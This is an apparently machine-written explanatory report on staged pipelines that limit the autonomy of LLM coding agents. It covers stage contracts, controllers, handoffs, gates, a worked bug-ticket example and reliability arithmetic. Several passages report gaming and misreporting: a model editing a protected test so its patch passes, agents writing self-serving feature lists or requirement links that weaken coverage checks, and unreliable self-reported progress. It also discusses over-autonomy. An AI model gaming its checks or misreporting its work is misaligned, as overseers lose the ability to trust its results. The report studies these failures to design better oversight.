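# Staged pipelines that limit the autonomy of LLM agents in software delivery

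## Pipelines, agent loops and what autonomy means

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, including program code. If the software around it lets it open files, run commands and read the results, it can take a change most of the way from a written request to working code. Such a system is usually called a coding agent. Its builders have to decide how much of the process to leave to the model. In an *agent loop*, the model chooses each action based on the results so far and decides when to stop. In a *pipeline*, or staged workflow, ordinary code fixes the order of the stages in advance and determines when each one ends.

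### From request to release

A small real example comes from scikit-learn, an open-source machine learning library for Python. Its code is kept in a *repository*, a shared store of the files and the history of every change to them. A user filed an *issue*, a written report to the maintainers, about a component that turns text into numbers. The component accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it.

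Somebody then has to decide whether this is a bug, find the code responsible, edit it, and write *tests*, small programs that run the code and check that it does what it should. The contributor submits the edit as a *pull request*, a proposed change that waits for checks and review before anyone merges it into the main copy. Automated systems rebuild the software and run the tests for each proposal (continuous integration), and can also take a merged change through the release steps to users (continuous deployment). Together, the two are called *CI/CD*. Before the merge, human reviewers also read the change and debate it. In this case, the debate led the contributors to add a warning that the setting had no use and would disappear in a later version, rather than make the setting work.

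A *gate* is a check that must pass before work advances. The tests and the review are both gates. A program runs the tests, and a person does the review, although some newer systems use a second model as the reviewer.

SWE-bench uses histories like this one to test coding agents. The agent receives the repository and the text of an issue and must write a patch, which hidden tests then grade (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Some of these tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they show whether the patch solves the issue. Others passed both before and after the fix, so they show whether the patch broke anything else. A system's *resolution rate* is the share of tasks on which it passes both sets of tests.

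OpenAI cited the scikit-learn issue as an example of a poor benchmark task, because the hidden test requires the exact wording of the warning, which the contributors worked out in a discussion the agent never sees. To filter out such tasks, 93 professional developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three people labelling each. OpenAI discarded 68.3%, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests rejected valid solutions. *SWE-bench Verified* consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. Most are small. The developers estimated that 196 would take under fifteen minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

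SWE-bench Verified became a standard benchmark, but a high score in 2026 is weak evidence of ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated, which means that models have seen the tasks or their solutions in training, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". Contamination probably has less effect on a comparison of two designs that run the same model on the same tasks, since both benefit from whatever the model has memorized.

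### The same task, two ways

A model on its own only produces text. The *harness* is the software around it that supplies context and tools, runs the actions specified in the model's output and enforces limits. The harness can greatly affect a model's performance. In 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a better one.

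Loops and pipelines are two kinds of harness, usually distinguished by definitions from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang published in December 2024. The terms needed defining because, as the programmer Simon Willison complained in a blog post about the guide, most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. Schluntz and Zhang reserved "workflow" for systems in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and "agent" for systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A workflow in their sense is roughly a pipeline, and an agent is a model in a loop.

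Suppose an agent loop gets the scikit-learn issue. The harness gives the model the issue text and tools for searching, reading and editing files and for running commands. The model calls the search tool with the component's name, and the harness returns the matches. The model opens the file and finds that the code always uses `copy=False`, regardless of the user's setting. It then has to decide what the code should do, and may well choose to make the setting work, since that appears to be the complaint. It edits the file, runs the tests, reads a failure, edits again and reports that it has finished. The model chose each of these steps and might choose different ones on another run.

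A pipeline for the same issue might have four *stages*, each a bounded piece of work with stated inputs, permitted tools, a required output and an exit check:

1. Specification. The model may read the repository but not change it. It returns a paragraph on what the component ought to do, and a maintainer approves or corrects the paragraph.
2. Location. The model returns a list of files to change. A program checks that the files exist.
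3. Repair. The model may edit only those files. A program runs the existing tests, and a failure sends the model back for another attempt, up to a *retry budget* of, say, three. After that the work goes to a person.
4. Submission. Fixed code, with no model involved, opens a pull request, and CI and human review follow as usual.

What passes between the stages (the paragraph, the file list, the patch) is a *handoff*.

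Both systems could produce the same ten-line patch, but they differ in who decides whether the ignored setting is a bug. In the loop, the model decides while writing the patch, and a reviewer has to notice that decision in the finished code. In the pipeline, a maintainer decides before any new code exists, but only because the designer included a specification stage at that point. Without that stage, the model would make the decision without flagging it, as in the loop.

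The designer also assumes that somebody can list the right files before editing starts. Anthropic was wary of that assumption in programming, where the number of files and the nature of each edit tend to depend on the task. It recommended workflows for well-defined work where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can hardcode the path. It considered coding a promising field for agents because tests can verify the result, but added that human review remained crucial. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, still used this advice as its starting point.

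The definitions don't separate pipelines from agent loops cleanly. Anthropic's list of workflows includes a pattern in which a central model breaks a task into subtasks and hands them to other models. Fixed code sets the overall structure, but the model decides what the subtasks are, so the pattern is closer to a loop when judged by who chooses the next step.

### Three meanings of autonomy

Pipelines are meant to limit autonomy, a term that causes more confusion than "agent". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way of classifying or measuring autonomy. In software delivery, people use the word for at least three things that vary independently: who chooses the next step, what the system may access or change, and how long it runs before a person checks its work.

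A system can be free to choose its steps but have almost no ability to change anything. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent with a planning mode. In this mode, the model can search and read freely but has no tool that changes anything, so the worst outcome is a bad plan, however long it runs.

Low autonomy can also come with high risk. If fixed code dictates every step of a pipeline and the final stage installs the patch on the servers that customers use, the model's mistakes still reach those customers. Some usage data suggest a similar pattern. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude rate nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for how independently the agent seemed to be acting. Deploying fixes to live web applications was among the riskier groups of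 actions, scoring 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for independence. Routine monitoring of system health scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for independence. These are a model's estimates, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

How long an agent runs without supervision is separate from what it can do with tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that can call only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision. It contrasts this agent with one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. The paper uses "autonomy" for acting without the user and "agency" for the capacity to act through tools.

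The time an agent works before a person checks on it can vary widely within one product, as it does with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, the user must approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers, so they seem to have changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising. The median turn, from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile was over 45 minutes in early January 2026, nearly double the figure three months earlier.

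None of the three is the same as ability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) grades what an agent can do on one scale and what an organisation allows it to do on another, much as a company may require a competent employee to get a signature. The scheme gives weight to whether people can undo an action. It classes a coding agent's commit (a saved change in the repository) as reversible and a command to a chemical plant as irreversible. Calling a commit reversible seems right if it waits in a pull request, but it's less clear if the repository's CI/CD releases every merged change automatically, because users may encounter a fault before anyone reverts it.

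The scheme also covers a common hybrid, in which an agent loop runs inside a stage. In the repair stage above, the model could run as a full agent loop and choose its next search, edit or test run. It would still have access only to the listed files, and it would have to stop at the exit check or when the retry budget ran out. It would therefore have plenty of autonomy in choosing steps, but little in what it can access or when it stops. Loops and pipelines therefore differ mainly in the outermost layer of a system, where either a model or fixed code decides when one piece of work ends and another begins.

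### How the designs developed

Long before language models existed, software teams used gates to catch the mistakes of human programmers. They set up automated builds that rejected code that would not compile, then added test suites, compulsory review and formal approval before release.

The first well-known attempts to organise language models for whole software projects were MetaGPT and ChatDev in 2023. Both copied the structure of a small company as well as its gates between stages, giving models roles such as programmer and tester and having them pass work along. In 2024, simpler designs dropped the role-play and ran a fixed sequence of steps to repair a bug. One of these, Agentless, was the best-performing open-source harness in OpenAI's first tests on SWE-bench Verified, where it resolved 33.2% of the tasks with GPT-4o.

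Agent loops then improved. Bui credits Claude Code with leading a shift towards agents that work in the terminal, the text window where developers already run builds and manage code, and reports that every major AI laboratory now offers one. In an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. These loops still have constraints, and much of the pipeline's structure is now part of the harness. OpenDev, for example, separates planning from execution, blocks dangerous commands and offers manual, semi-automatic and automatic approval.

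According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimated by October 2026 that agents working without human intervention completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. This is a company's estimate about its own work, and the tasks include analysis and communication. Agents completed 25% of the tasks closer to this report's subject, which involved writing software to run and serve models.

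Most of the much larger numbers in circulation measure something else. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of tasks that an agent completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR stresses that this measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, and since May 2026 it has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while ordinary work is messier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to argue that the gap between such benchmarks and real work is wide and growing.

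That leaves two questions. The first is whether pipelines do better than loops when both run the same model on the same work at a similar cost. We can't tell from a trial that also changes what the system may touch or gives only one side a human reviewer. Public rankings don't help much either, since the SWE-bench leaderboard mixes simple loops with different designs. The second question is whether *over-autonomy* is the main way coding agents fail. An agent is over-autonomous when it acts beyond what people asked or allowed, or decides for itself something that a gate should have checked. An agent that quietly made scikit-learn's `copy` setting work, when the maintainers wanted to retire it, would arguably be a case. If the agent knew what they wanted but wrote faulty code, that would be a mistake rather than over-autonomy, and it is not obvious that less freedom would have prevented it.

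## How a staged pipeline is built

The simplest staged pipeline is a chain of model calls in which each call works on the previous call's output after a program has checked it. Anthropic's guide calls this pattern prompt chaining and describes it as a trade-off in which the job takes longer but each call has less to do. A pipeline for software delivery adds a written contract for every stage, a controller that enforces the contracts, and rules for handling failed checks.

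### The contract of a stage

The survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes a stage as a group of actions that lead to an output or decision that later work requires. By this standard, "Write a test that fails because of the bug" is a better stage than "Look into the bug", which doesn't specify an output. A stage's contract sets its inputs, permitted tools, required output, exit check and retry limit, and what happens when the retries run out.

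Designers often deliberately limit the input to each stage. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for long agent tasks in which every stage is a separate model run. Each prompt contains a short header shared by all stages and the instructions for the current stage. The model never sees the instructions for later stages, so it can't skip ahead.

The surest way to restrict a model's tools is to leave them out of the harness, since a model can't call a tool that the harness doesn't offer. Huang and colleagues treat the ability to withhold tools as the one property that the underlying software must have. If the software can restrict a tool only through an instruction in the prompt, the model may ignore that instruction.

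Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, sorts agents into five permission tiers. Agents that explore or review code can only read it. Agents that write documents can edit files in declared folders but can't run commands. Coding agents and release agents can do both, and the orchestrator, which coordinates the others, has no tool limits. The installer rejects any agent whose definition exceeds its tier's permissions. At run time, enforcement depends on the harness. According to Madatha's June 2026 account, Claude Code blocked calls outside the declared list, while Codex, Windsurf and some others did little or nothing to enforce it. A contract can also set limits file by file. The one in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) marks files as editable, inspect-only, required or protected.

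The required output must include evidence that a program can inspect at the exit check. According to Huang and colleagues, a rule can move from the prompt into a gate if it meets four conditions: (1) a program can decide whether the work satisfies the rule, (2) a lasting file proves it, (3) the rule applies at the boundary between stages, and (4) the designer could delete the sentence from the prompt without losing any other information for the model. "Run the whole test suite before finishing" meets all four, with the test log as evidence. "Write readable code" fails the first, so it stays in the prompt as advice.

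Madatha sets the retry budget to three attempts by default, and a team can change it to any number from one to five. The default is based on research in which models got much worse at debugging within two or three tries, but Madatha doesn't claim that three is best for every team. No one has measured how much time the stages and checks in this system add.

### The controller

The controller is ordinary code. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) defends this division of labour on the ground that a model samples all its answers, including its answer to "what next?", while looping and stopping have to happen exactly as specified. A minimal controller might look like this:

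```
stage = first stage; attempts = 0; returns = 0

repeat:
    output   = run(stage, its inputs, its permitted tools)
    attempts = attempts + 1
    verdict  = gate(stage, output)

    if verdict is PASS:
        save the output and the progress record
        if this is the last stage: finish
        stage = next stage; attempts = 0

    else if the fault lies in an earlier stage and returns < 2:
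        discard all outputs from that stage onward
        stage = that earlier stage; attempts = 0
        returns = returns + 1
        add the gate's findings to its inputs

    else if the fault lies in this stage and attempts < 3:
        add the gate's findings to its inputs

    else:
        escalate to a person, who can change the inputs,
        choose a stage to resume from, or cancel the job
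```

This is a *state machine*, meaning that the system is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them only by fixed rules. The quality of the model's work affects which branch the controller takes, but the model can't add a branch.

The limit on returns stops two stages from passing a job back and forth indefinitely, since every return resets the count of attempts. With *n* stages, *a* attempts at each and *r* returns, the controller makes at most *n* × *a* × (*r* + 1) runs before it finishes or calls a person. For five stages, three attempts and two returns, that is 45 runs. Few jobs would come near that number, but a team can use it to work out the largest possible bill before starting.

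Real controllers differ in the branches they include. The one in *StateGate* has no path back to an earlier stage. It reruns a failed stage with a list of the missing items, and when the retries run out, it stops the whole job and prints a report. In Madatha's system, a reviewer's rejection sends the work back only to the start of the phase under review. It also resets the count of attempts, because Madatha treats the rejection as a new mandate. The cap therefore limits how long the agent keeps trying without a person, but not the total number of attempts in a job. *MarkovSim* (2026), a harness for engineering simulations, adds a crash state from which the work can resume. With such a state, a controller doesn't have to count a dropped connection as a failed attempt.

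The controller also needs a record of progress that the agent can't alter. In Huang and colleagues' system, the agent writes its own account of what it has done, and the controller keeps a separate record that the agent can't write to. Only the controller's record determines the next step. The controller saves this record after every advance, so an interrupted job can resume without repeating the gates it has already passed.

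### Handoffs

*Work Agents* notes that a handoff may confirm an input or authorise further work as well as deliver a file, and an approved specification does all three. Designers usually give the handoff a *schema*, a fixed list of fields and the kind of value each one holds. For example, a stage that locates a bug might have to return a list of file paths and a sentence of explanation for each.

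*Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of enforcing a schema. A program can check the finished output and send it back with an error message if it is malformed, or the software that runs the model can restrict each word as the model produces it, so that malformed output never appears. The paper makes this distinction for tool calls, but designers can treat handoffs the same way. Neither method ensures that the content is correct, so a correctly formatted list can still name the wrong files.

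A schema also does little to restrict the work inside a stage, since it only fixes what the model passes on. When Menzo and colleagues classified the agent systems used in particle physics, they put those with structured handoffs next to the entirely free-form ones, because in both the model can write any code to do the physics. A designer who wants more control has to limit the tools as well, for instance by having the model fill in a configuration file for established software instead of writing its own.

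Many pipelines start each stage with a fresh *context*, the text given to the model. In *GVS5H* (2026), a system for programming problems, one model plays every role except the verifier, and the harness starts a new context each time it calls the model. Files on disk carry the problem, a plan, a task list, curated notes and the current solution from one role to the next. This keeps each context short and free of long discussions of abandoned theories.

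A stage that works only from files misses anything the files leave out. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a worker that computes a useful result but never reports it to whatever writes the final verdict, so the result is lost. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) counted a similar loss in 29 of 292 builds, where an orchestrating model had the exact name of a required field but never passed it to the sub-agent that wrote the code. The true rate is probably higher, because the count excludes details that arrived only after the sub-agent had written the code. The problem doesn't arise if the same agent reads the requirements and writes the program.

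Prohibitions can also be lost in a handoff. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), restrictions survived in all 120 runs in which the next role received the original state directly, but in only 72.2% of the 72 runs in which a model had shortened the handoff while keeping its schema. No agent in those 72 runs took the forbidden action. A simple precaution is to attach the original ticket and its restrictions, word for word, to every handoff.

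The handoff should also show which parts a program recorded and which parts a model wrote. *Handoff Debt* (2026) gives a template for passing on an unfinished bug fix. A program fills in the changed files, the last test command and its result. The outgoing agent adds its understanding of the problem, its remaining doubts and a suggested next action. The next agent can rely on the test result, but should treat the outgoing agent's notes as opinion.

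### What decides, and who may say that a stage is finished

A compiler is the easiest gate to use. It turns source code into a runnable program and reports an error if it can't. Success shows that the code is well formed but is little evidence that it does the right thing. Tests check behaviour. The two groups of tests in SWE-bench, one for the fix and one for existing behaviour, also work as an exit check. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a feature over several stages, runs both groups after each stage and requires both to pass. It calls these checks stage gates, but they only measure the agent's work, so they aren't gates in the sense used here. When a check fails, the benchmark neither tells the agent nor undoes the work, and the next stage starts from the faulty code.

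A changed-file check compares the files an agent altered with the files it had permission to alter. Designers have to decide what the check covers and what happens when it fails. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), any change outside the declared files should stop the round, but the check can't detect writes outside the folder that holds the deliverable.

Some questions need judgement, such as whether a patch removes the cause of a bug or only the symptom. A second model can answer them, and its verdict is more useful if the designer limits what it sees and what it may claim. *Reveree* (2026) examines the records of agents that reverse-engineer software. It looks for hard evidence first and consults a model judge only where there is none and the question is about comprehension. The judge answers only about named stages, isn't told whether the run succeeded, and must quote the step that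 supports each positive finding, or the stage earns no credit. *Reveree* works after the run, but a live gate could use the same rules. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* also limits the reviewer to reporting defects from a fixed list, without repairing them, so it never has to approve its own edits.

A person is the slowest gate, and the only one with the authority to settle what the software ought to do.

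Gates also differ in who may declare a stage finished. In the later stages of AnalysisAgent, described in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), the agent does so itself. In other pipelines, the agent can ask to move on but a checker decides, the controller runs the check whenever the model stops, or the work waits until a person releases it. An agent's own report may be unreliable. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested whether models could report which stage of a task they had reached. GPT-5.6 Sol named the right stage 95.5% of the time before it had acted, but only 42.3% of the time in the middle of the task and 67.5% at the end, even with lenient marking of the format. Naming a stage isn't the same as judging whether the work is good enough, but a model that misidentifies its stage this often is a poor choice for deciding when to advance. *How Strongly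 Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) avoids the problem by counting a step as done only when the agent produces a valid receipt code for it, even if the agent says it has finished.

A gate can also pass everything without anybody noticing. Huang and colleagues' framework tests for this by damaging a simulated output and checking that the gate reports an error. Their one experiment, a security audit with a single hidden vulnerability, shows that a pipeline can produce a huge output with very little analysis. A rival pipeline had gates between its stages but let the agent report its own progress within them. It converted 25,232 files into readable source code, but only 19 of them entered the analysis, and it missed the vulnerability. *StateGate* converted 178, analysed them all and found it. A single task can't establish that one method is better than another.

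### UCAgent, a pipeline with 31 stages

Chip designers have to find mistakes before manufacture, because correcting a finished chip means making it again. In *UCAgent*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that writes and runs tests for parts of a chip. A chip design is code, so the job is much like writing a test suite for somebody else's program.

UCAgent first converts the design into a Python package, since models have seen far more Python than hardware code and write it more reliably. The model then analyses the specification, lists the features to test, builds the test environment, defines how to measure coverage (the share of those features that the tests exercise), and writes and runs the tests. By default the pipeline splits this work into 31 stages, although the paper's discussion of limitations gives the number as 26. Some stages, such as the one that builds stand-ins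 for other components, run only if a design needs them. A plain text file defines each stage's task, output files and checkers, and engineers can rearrange the pipeline by editing it.

Inside a stage, the model runs in an agent loop and chooses which tools to call. Three of the tools connect it to the controller: `GetCurrentTips` returns the current instructions, `Check` runs the checkers, and `Complete` runs the checkers and has the controller advance to the next stage if the output passes. If the output fails, the model gets specific error messages and stays in the current stage.

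Some checks span several stages. When Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-Plus turn the specification of a serial port into a feature list and then into a coverage model, it changed "overrun" to "overflow" and invented an "underrun" case that the design didn't include. UCAgent therefore makes the LLM label every feature in the specification, down to single conditions such as `CK-FP32` for addition at 32-bit precision, and reuse the same labels in the coverage code and the tests. A checker then looks for labels that appear only in the code, which point to an invented or misnamed feature, and labels that appear only in the specification, which point to an omission.

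The designers arrived at the 31 stages by repeatedly dividing those that failed their checks most often. The controller records how often each stage fails.

In tests on four modules with three models from 2025, runs took between 40 and 180 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 67 checks while writing tests for the serial port but still finished. Under Madatha's cap of three attempts, that job would almost certainly have gone to a person. UCAgent also found three previously unknown bugs in a unit that adds floating-point numbers. It couldn't complete the default workflow on the largest module, which has 155,408 lines, and engineers had to step in to finish it within eight hours. Wang and colleagues didn't run the same models without the stages, so their results don't show how much the stages contributed.

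The default gates are also weaker than one would expect from the number of stages. UnityChip's documentation page, *UCAgent*, describes the Python checkers as heuristic and notes that only these are on by default. A team that wants better quality can add a model as a second check and, for "delivery level" work, a person as a third. At a stage marked for human inspection, the agent can't continue until someone types a command to release it. A separate option has a model suggest changes once a stage has failed more than three times.

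### One bug ticket, from report to merge

For example, an online shop sells mugs at €9.97 each. A customer files a ticket because three mugs with a 10% discount code cost €26.92 in the basket but €26.91 on the receipt. A pipeline for this ticket could have the following stages.

| Stage | What the model may write | What passes on | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | One new test file | A failing test | The test fails on the unchanged code, with the wrong total from the ticket |
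| Locate | Nothing | A list of files with reasons | The files exist, and the failing test runs code in them |
| Patch | The listed files only | The edited lines | The program builds, no other file has changed, and the new test passes |
| Validate | Nothing (no model runs) | A test report | Every test in the repository passes |
| Review | Nothing (no model runs) | Approval or comments | A maintainer reads the patch and the report |

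*Reproduce.* The model writes a test, with prices in cents:

```
def test_discounted_mugs():
    basket = Basket(discount=10)
    basket.add("mug", price=997, quantity=3)
    assert basket.total() == 2691
```

The gate runs the test against the existing code. The test fails because the total is 2692, which matches the ticket. If it had failed because of a misspelt name, the gate would have sent the test back.

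*Locate.* A fresh model run receives the ticket and the failing test. It can read and search but not edit, and it returns this:

```
file:   basket/totals.py
reason: takes 10% off the whole order and rounds once (2691.9 -> 2692);
        the receipt rounds each mug first (897.3 -> 897, times 3 = 2691)
```

*Patch.* The model changes `totals.py` so that it rounds each mug. It then runs the older tests and finds that one of them now fails, because it expects a single rounding per order. The model edits that test too. The new test passes and the program builds, but the gate rejects the work:

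```
REJECTED: tests/test_totals.py has changed and is not on the list
```

On its second attempt, the model restores the old test and submits only the change to `totals.py`. The gate accepts it.

*Validate.* The old test fails, as it was bound to. The controller returns the ticket to the patch stage with the error message. Two more patches pass the patch gate and fail validation in the same way, since no code can satisfy both tests. With both returns used, the controller escalates. The maintainer receives a note that follows the template in *Handoff Debt*:

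```
Recorded by the controller
  changed files:  basket/totals.py
  last command:   run all tests
  result:         1 failed, tests/test_totals.py
  state:          unresolved, 2 of 2 returns used
Written by the model
  doubt:          the old and new tests need different rounding rules
  next step:      decide which rule the shop uses
```

The maintainer asks the accounts department, which confirms that the shop should round each item. She corrects the old test herself and resumes the job at validation, where everything passes.

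*Review.* She reads the patch, the new test and the report, and merges the change.

The model's rejected edit was correct. If the accounts department had answered the other way, the same edit would have spread the error from the receipt to the basket and removed the only test that could catch it. The gate could not distinguish these cases, but it ensured that someone with the authority to choose a rounding rule made the choice. This took two pointless patches and an interruption. A better contract would require escalation as soon as a patch breaks a test that the agent may not edit, since further attempts are unlikely to help.

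### How much freedom remains

Two pipelines with the same five stage names can leave the model very different amounts of freedom, partly because their stages differ in size. A single "fix the bug" stage that ends when the test suite passes is an agent loop with a check at the end. Smaller stages give more specific error messages and catch mistakes sooner, but each one adds a handoff where details can be lost and assumes that the designer knows the right order of work. UCAgent's record of failures shows where to split a stage, but not where to merge two.

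A loop inside a stage gives the model back some of the freedom that the outer structure removes. In UCAgent, the model can choose its tools but not the order of the stages. *GVS5H* gives the model much more freedom. The harness fixes the order in which models are called, but a manager model chooses each next task and can declare the problem solved. Judged by who decides when a piece of work ends, it is closer to an agent loop than its diagram suggests.

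Agents often need to backtrack. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) charts how coding agents move between phases. In one run of SWE-agent, an agent loop that repairs code, the model located the fault, patched it, went back to locating, patched again and only then validated. A pipeline without a return path would have forced the model to keep patching the wrong place or give up. Madatha's rule, which sends rejected work back only to the phase under review, has a similar weakness if the mistake lies in the design. Letting agents move freely in both directions removes this weakness, but the fixed order then does little to constrain them.

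The last choice is whether the agent can change its own gates. In the obvious case, shown by the mug ticket, the model edits a test, and a list of protected files prevents this. A gate is harder to protect when it checks the work against something the agent supplied. Madatha's system flags any changed file that isn't linked to a requirement, but the coding agent records those links, so it could link every file it touches. Madatha acknowledges that this check relies on the agent to record the links correctly. Agents in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* added numbered amendments to their task file mid-round. The workflow had no rule for amending the file, but the researchers approved the amendments.

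UCAgent has the same problem, since the model writes the feature list that defines full coverage. GPT-5 consistently covered 100% of its features, but it listed an average of 73 test conditions per module, compared with 137 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three models reached 100% on a module that divides integers, yet Qwen3-Coder-Plus repeatedly got the expected result wrong for the most negative number divided by −1, a well-known special case whose answer the published standard defines. A short or careless list is easier to complete, and a checker that compares the tests with the list can't detect what the list omits. An engineer might notice omissions by inspecting the list before the model writes any tests, and UCAgent can pause for that inspection if the team enables it.

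## Theoretical arguments for and against a fixed sequence

The most common argument for dividing a job into checked stages is that a small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance of failure over many steps. If a job takes *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the job, then the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step job succeeds only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

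### How errors compound

Real agents roughly follow this pattern. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that agents' results on METR's research-engineering tasks fit a model with a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need. On that model, an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. The fit suggested to Ord that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. He later dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The risk seems to fall as a task proceeds, so agents do better on very long tasks than the model predicts, and worse on short ones.

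Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested directly whether multiplying the success rates of individual steps predicts the success rate of a whole chain. They gave GPT-6 Astra 100 chains of 16 calculations, each of which used the previous answer. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong, so independent errors would leave 44.8% of chains correct. The actual figure was 51%, a difference that chance could explain. But the error rate varied sharply between points in a chain, so a single rate did not describe the data.

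When some jobs are harder than others, *p*ⁿ underestimates how many jobs succeed. If half of all jobs never fail and the other half have *p* = 0.90, the average step still succeeds 95% of the time, but 56% of the jobs succeed instead of 36%. Such a mixture would also produce Ord's falling risk, since the hard jobs tend to fail early and leave the easy ones.

The chances of success at each step multiply in agent loops as much as in pipelines, because a loop also takes many steps that depend on each other. Splitting a job into stages does not improve the overall chance of success unless something between the stages catches errors.

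### What a gate adds

Suppose a gate accepts wrong work with probability *a* (the false-accept rate) and rejects correct work with probability *r* (the false-reject rate). After each rejection, the model redoes the stage from scratch until the gate accepts the result.

Take 10,000 attempts with *p* = 0.95, *a* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.05. The model gets 9,500 right, and the gate accepts 9,025 of those. It gets 500 wrong, and the gate accepts 100. Rejected attempts go in the bin, so 9,025 of the 9,125 accepted attempts are correct, or 98.9%. In general, the chance that accepted work is correct is

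```
q = p(1 − r) / [ p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a ]
```

Zhao and colleagues prove an equivalent formula and show that, if every stage has the same rates, *n* stages succeed with probability *q*ⁿ. Twenty gated stages succeed about 80% of the time and take an average of 22 attempts instead of 20. With *a* = 0.8, they succeed 42% of the time, only slightly more often than with no gate.

The gate multiplies the odds that a stage is right by (1 − *r*)/*a*, which is 4.75 in the good case and about 1.2 in the poor one. When *a* equals 1 − *r*, the gate accepts right and wrong work equally often, so the odds don't change. False rejects waste money and also lower the success rate, because every extra attempt is another chance for the gate to accept wrong work. If *r* rises to 0.5 while *a* stays at 0.2, the twenty stages need about 41 attempts and succeed only 66% of the time.

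More frequent checks aren't always better either. Zhao and colleagues calculate the best interval between checks, assuming that checks are perfect and that a failure sends the model back to the last checkpoint. With a 5% error rate, the interval that minimizes total effort is about four steps if a check takes as much effort as a step, and about eleven if it takes sixteen times as much. A gate that takes a lot of effort, such as human review, therefore belongs at the end of a long stage.

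### Repeated mistakes and limited retries

All these figures hold only if retries are independent, but a model that has misread the ticket will probably misread it again. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which some steps have no chance of a correct attempt, so no number of retries can fix them.

The table compares the two extremes for twenty stages, with *a* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.05. Errors are either independent, so every attempt has a 5% chance of being wrong, or repeated, so the model always fails on 5% of stages and never on the rest.

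| Errors and retries | Finished and correct | Finished but wrong | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Independent, unlimited retries | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Independent, three attempts | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Repeated, unlimited retries | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Repeated, three attempts | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

(The last row adds up to more than 1 because of rounding.)

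If errors are independent between attempts, allowing three attempts works almost as well as allowing unlimited retries, while allowing only one would send 84% of jobs to a person. If the model repeats its errors and retries are unlimited, the gate is worthless, because the model keeps submitting wrong work until the gate accepts it. Limiting retries in that case doesn't make more jobs succeed, but it turns most of the silent failures into requests for help.

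Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, point out that published reliability figures usually leave out the number of attempts. If a gate has probability *a* of accepting wrong work on each attempt, and the work stays wrong, the chance that it is accepted within *m* attempts is 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵐ. For *a* = 0.2, that is 49% after three attempts and 89% after ten. The formula assumes that verdicts are independent, which suits a model judge better than a test suite that always gives the same verdict on the same patch. It could still underestimate the chance of a wrong acceptance, because the agent may learn from each rejection how to satisfy the gate instead of doing the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave the size of this effect as an open question.

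The gate can also miss the same errors as the model. Two independent gates with *a* = 0.2 at every stage would raise the success rate for twenty stages from 80% to 95%, but a second gate that misses exactly the same errors as the first would add nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite their own companion study, in which two instances of one model worked in sequence and, when either failed, both failed 90% of the time. This is only indirect evidence, since neither instance was a gate, but it is relevant because models increasingly write the tests as well as the code.

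### Loops that repair their own mistakes

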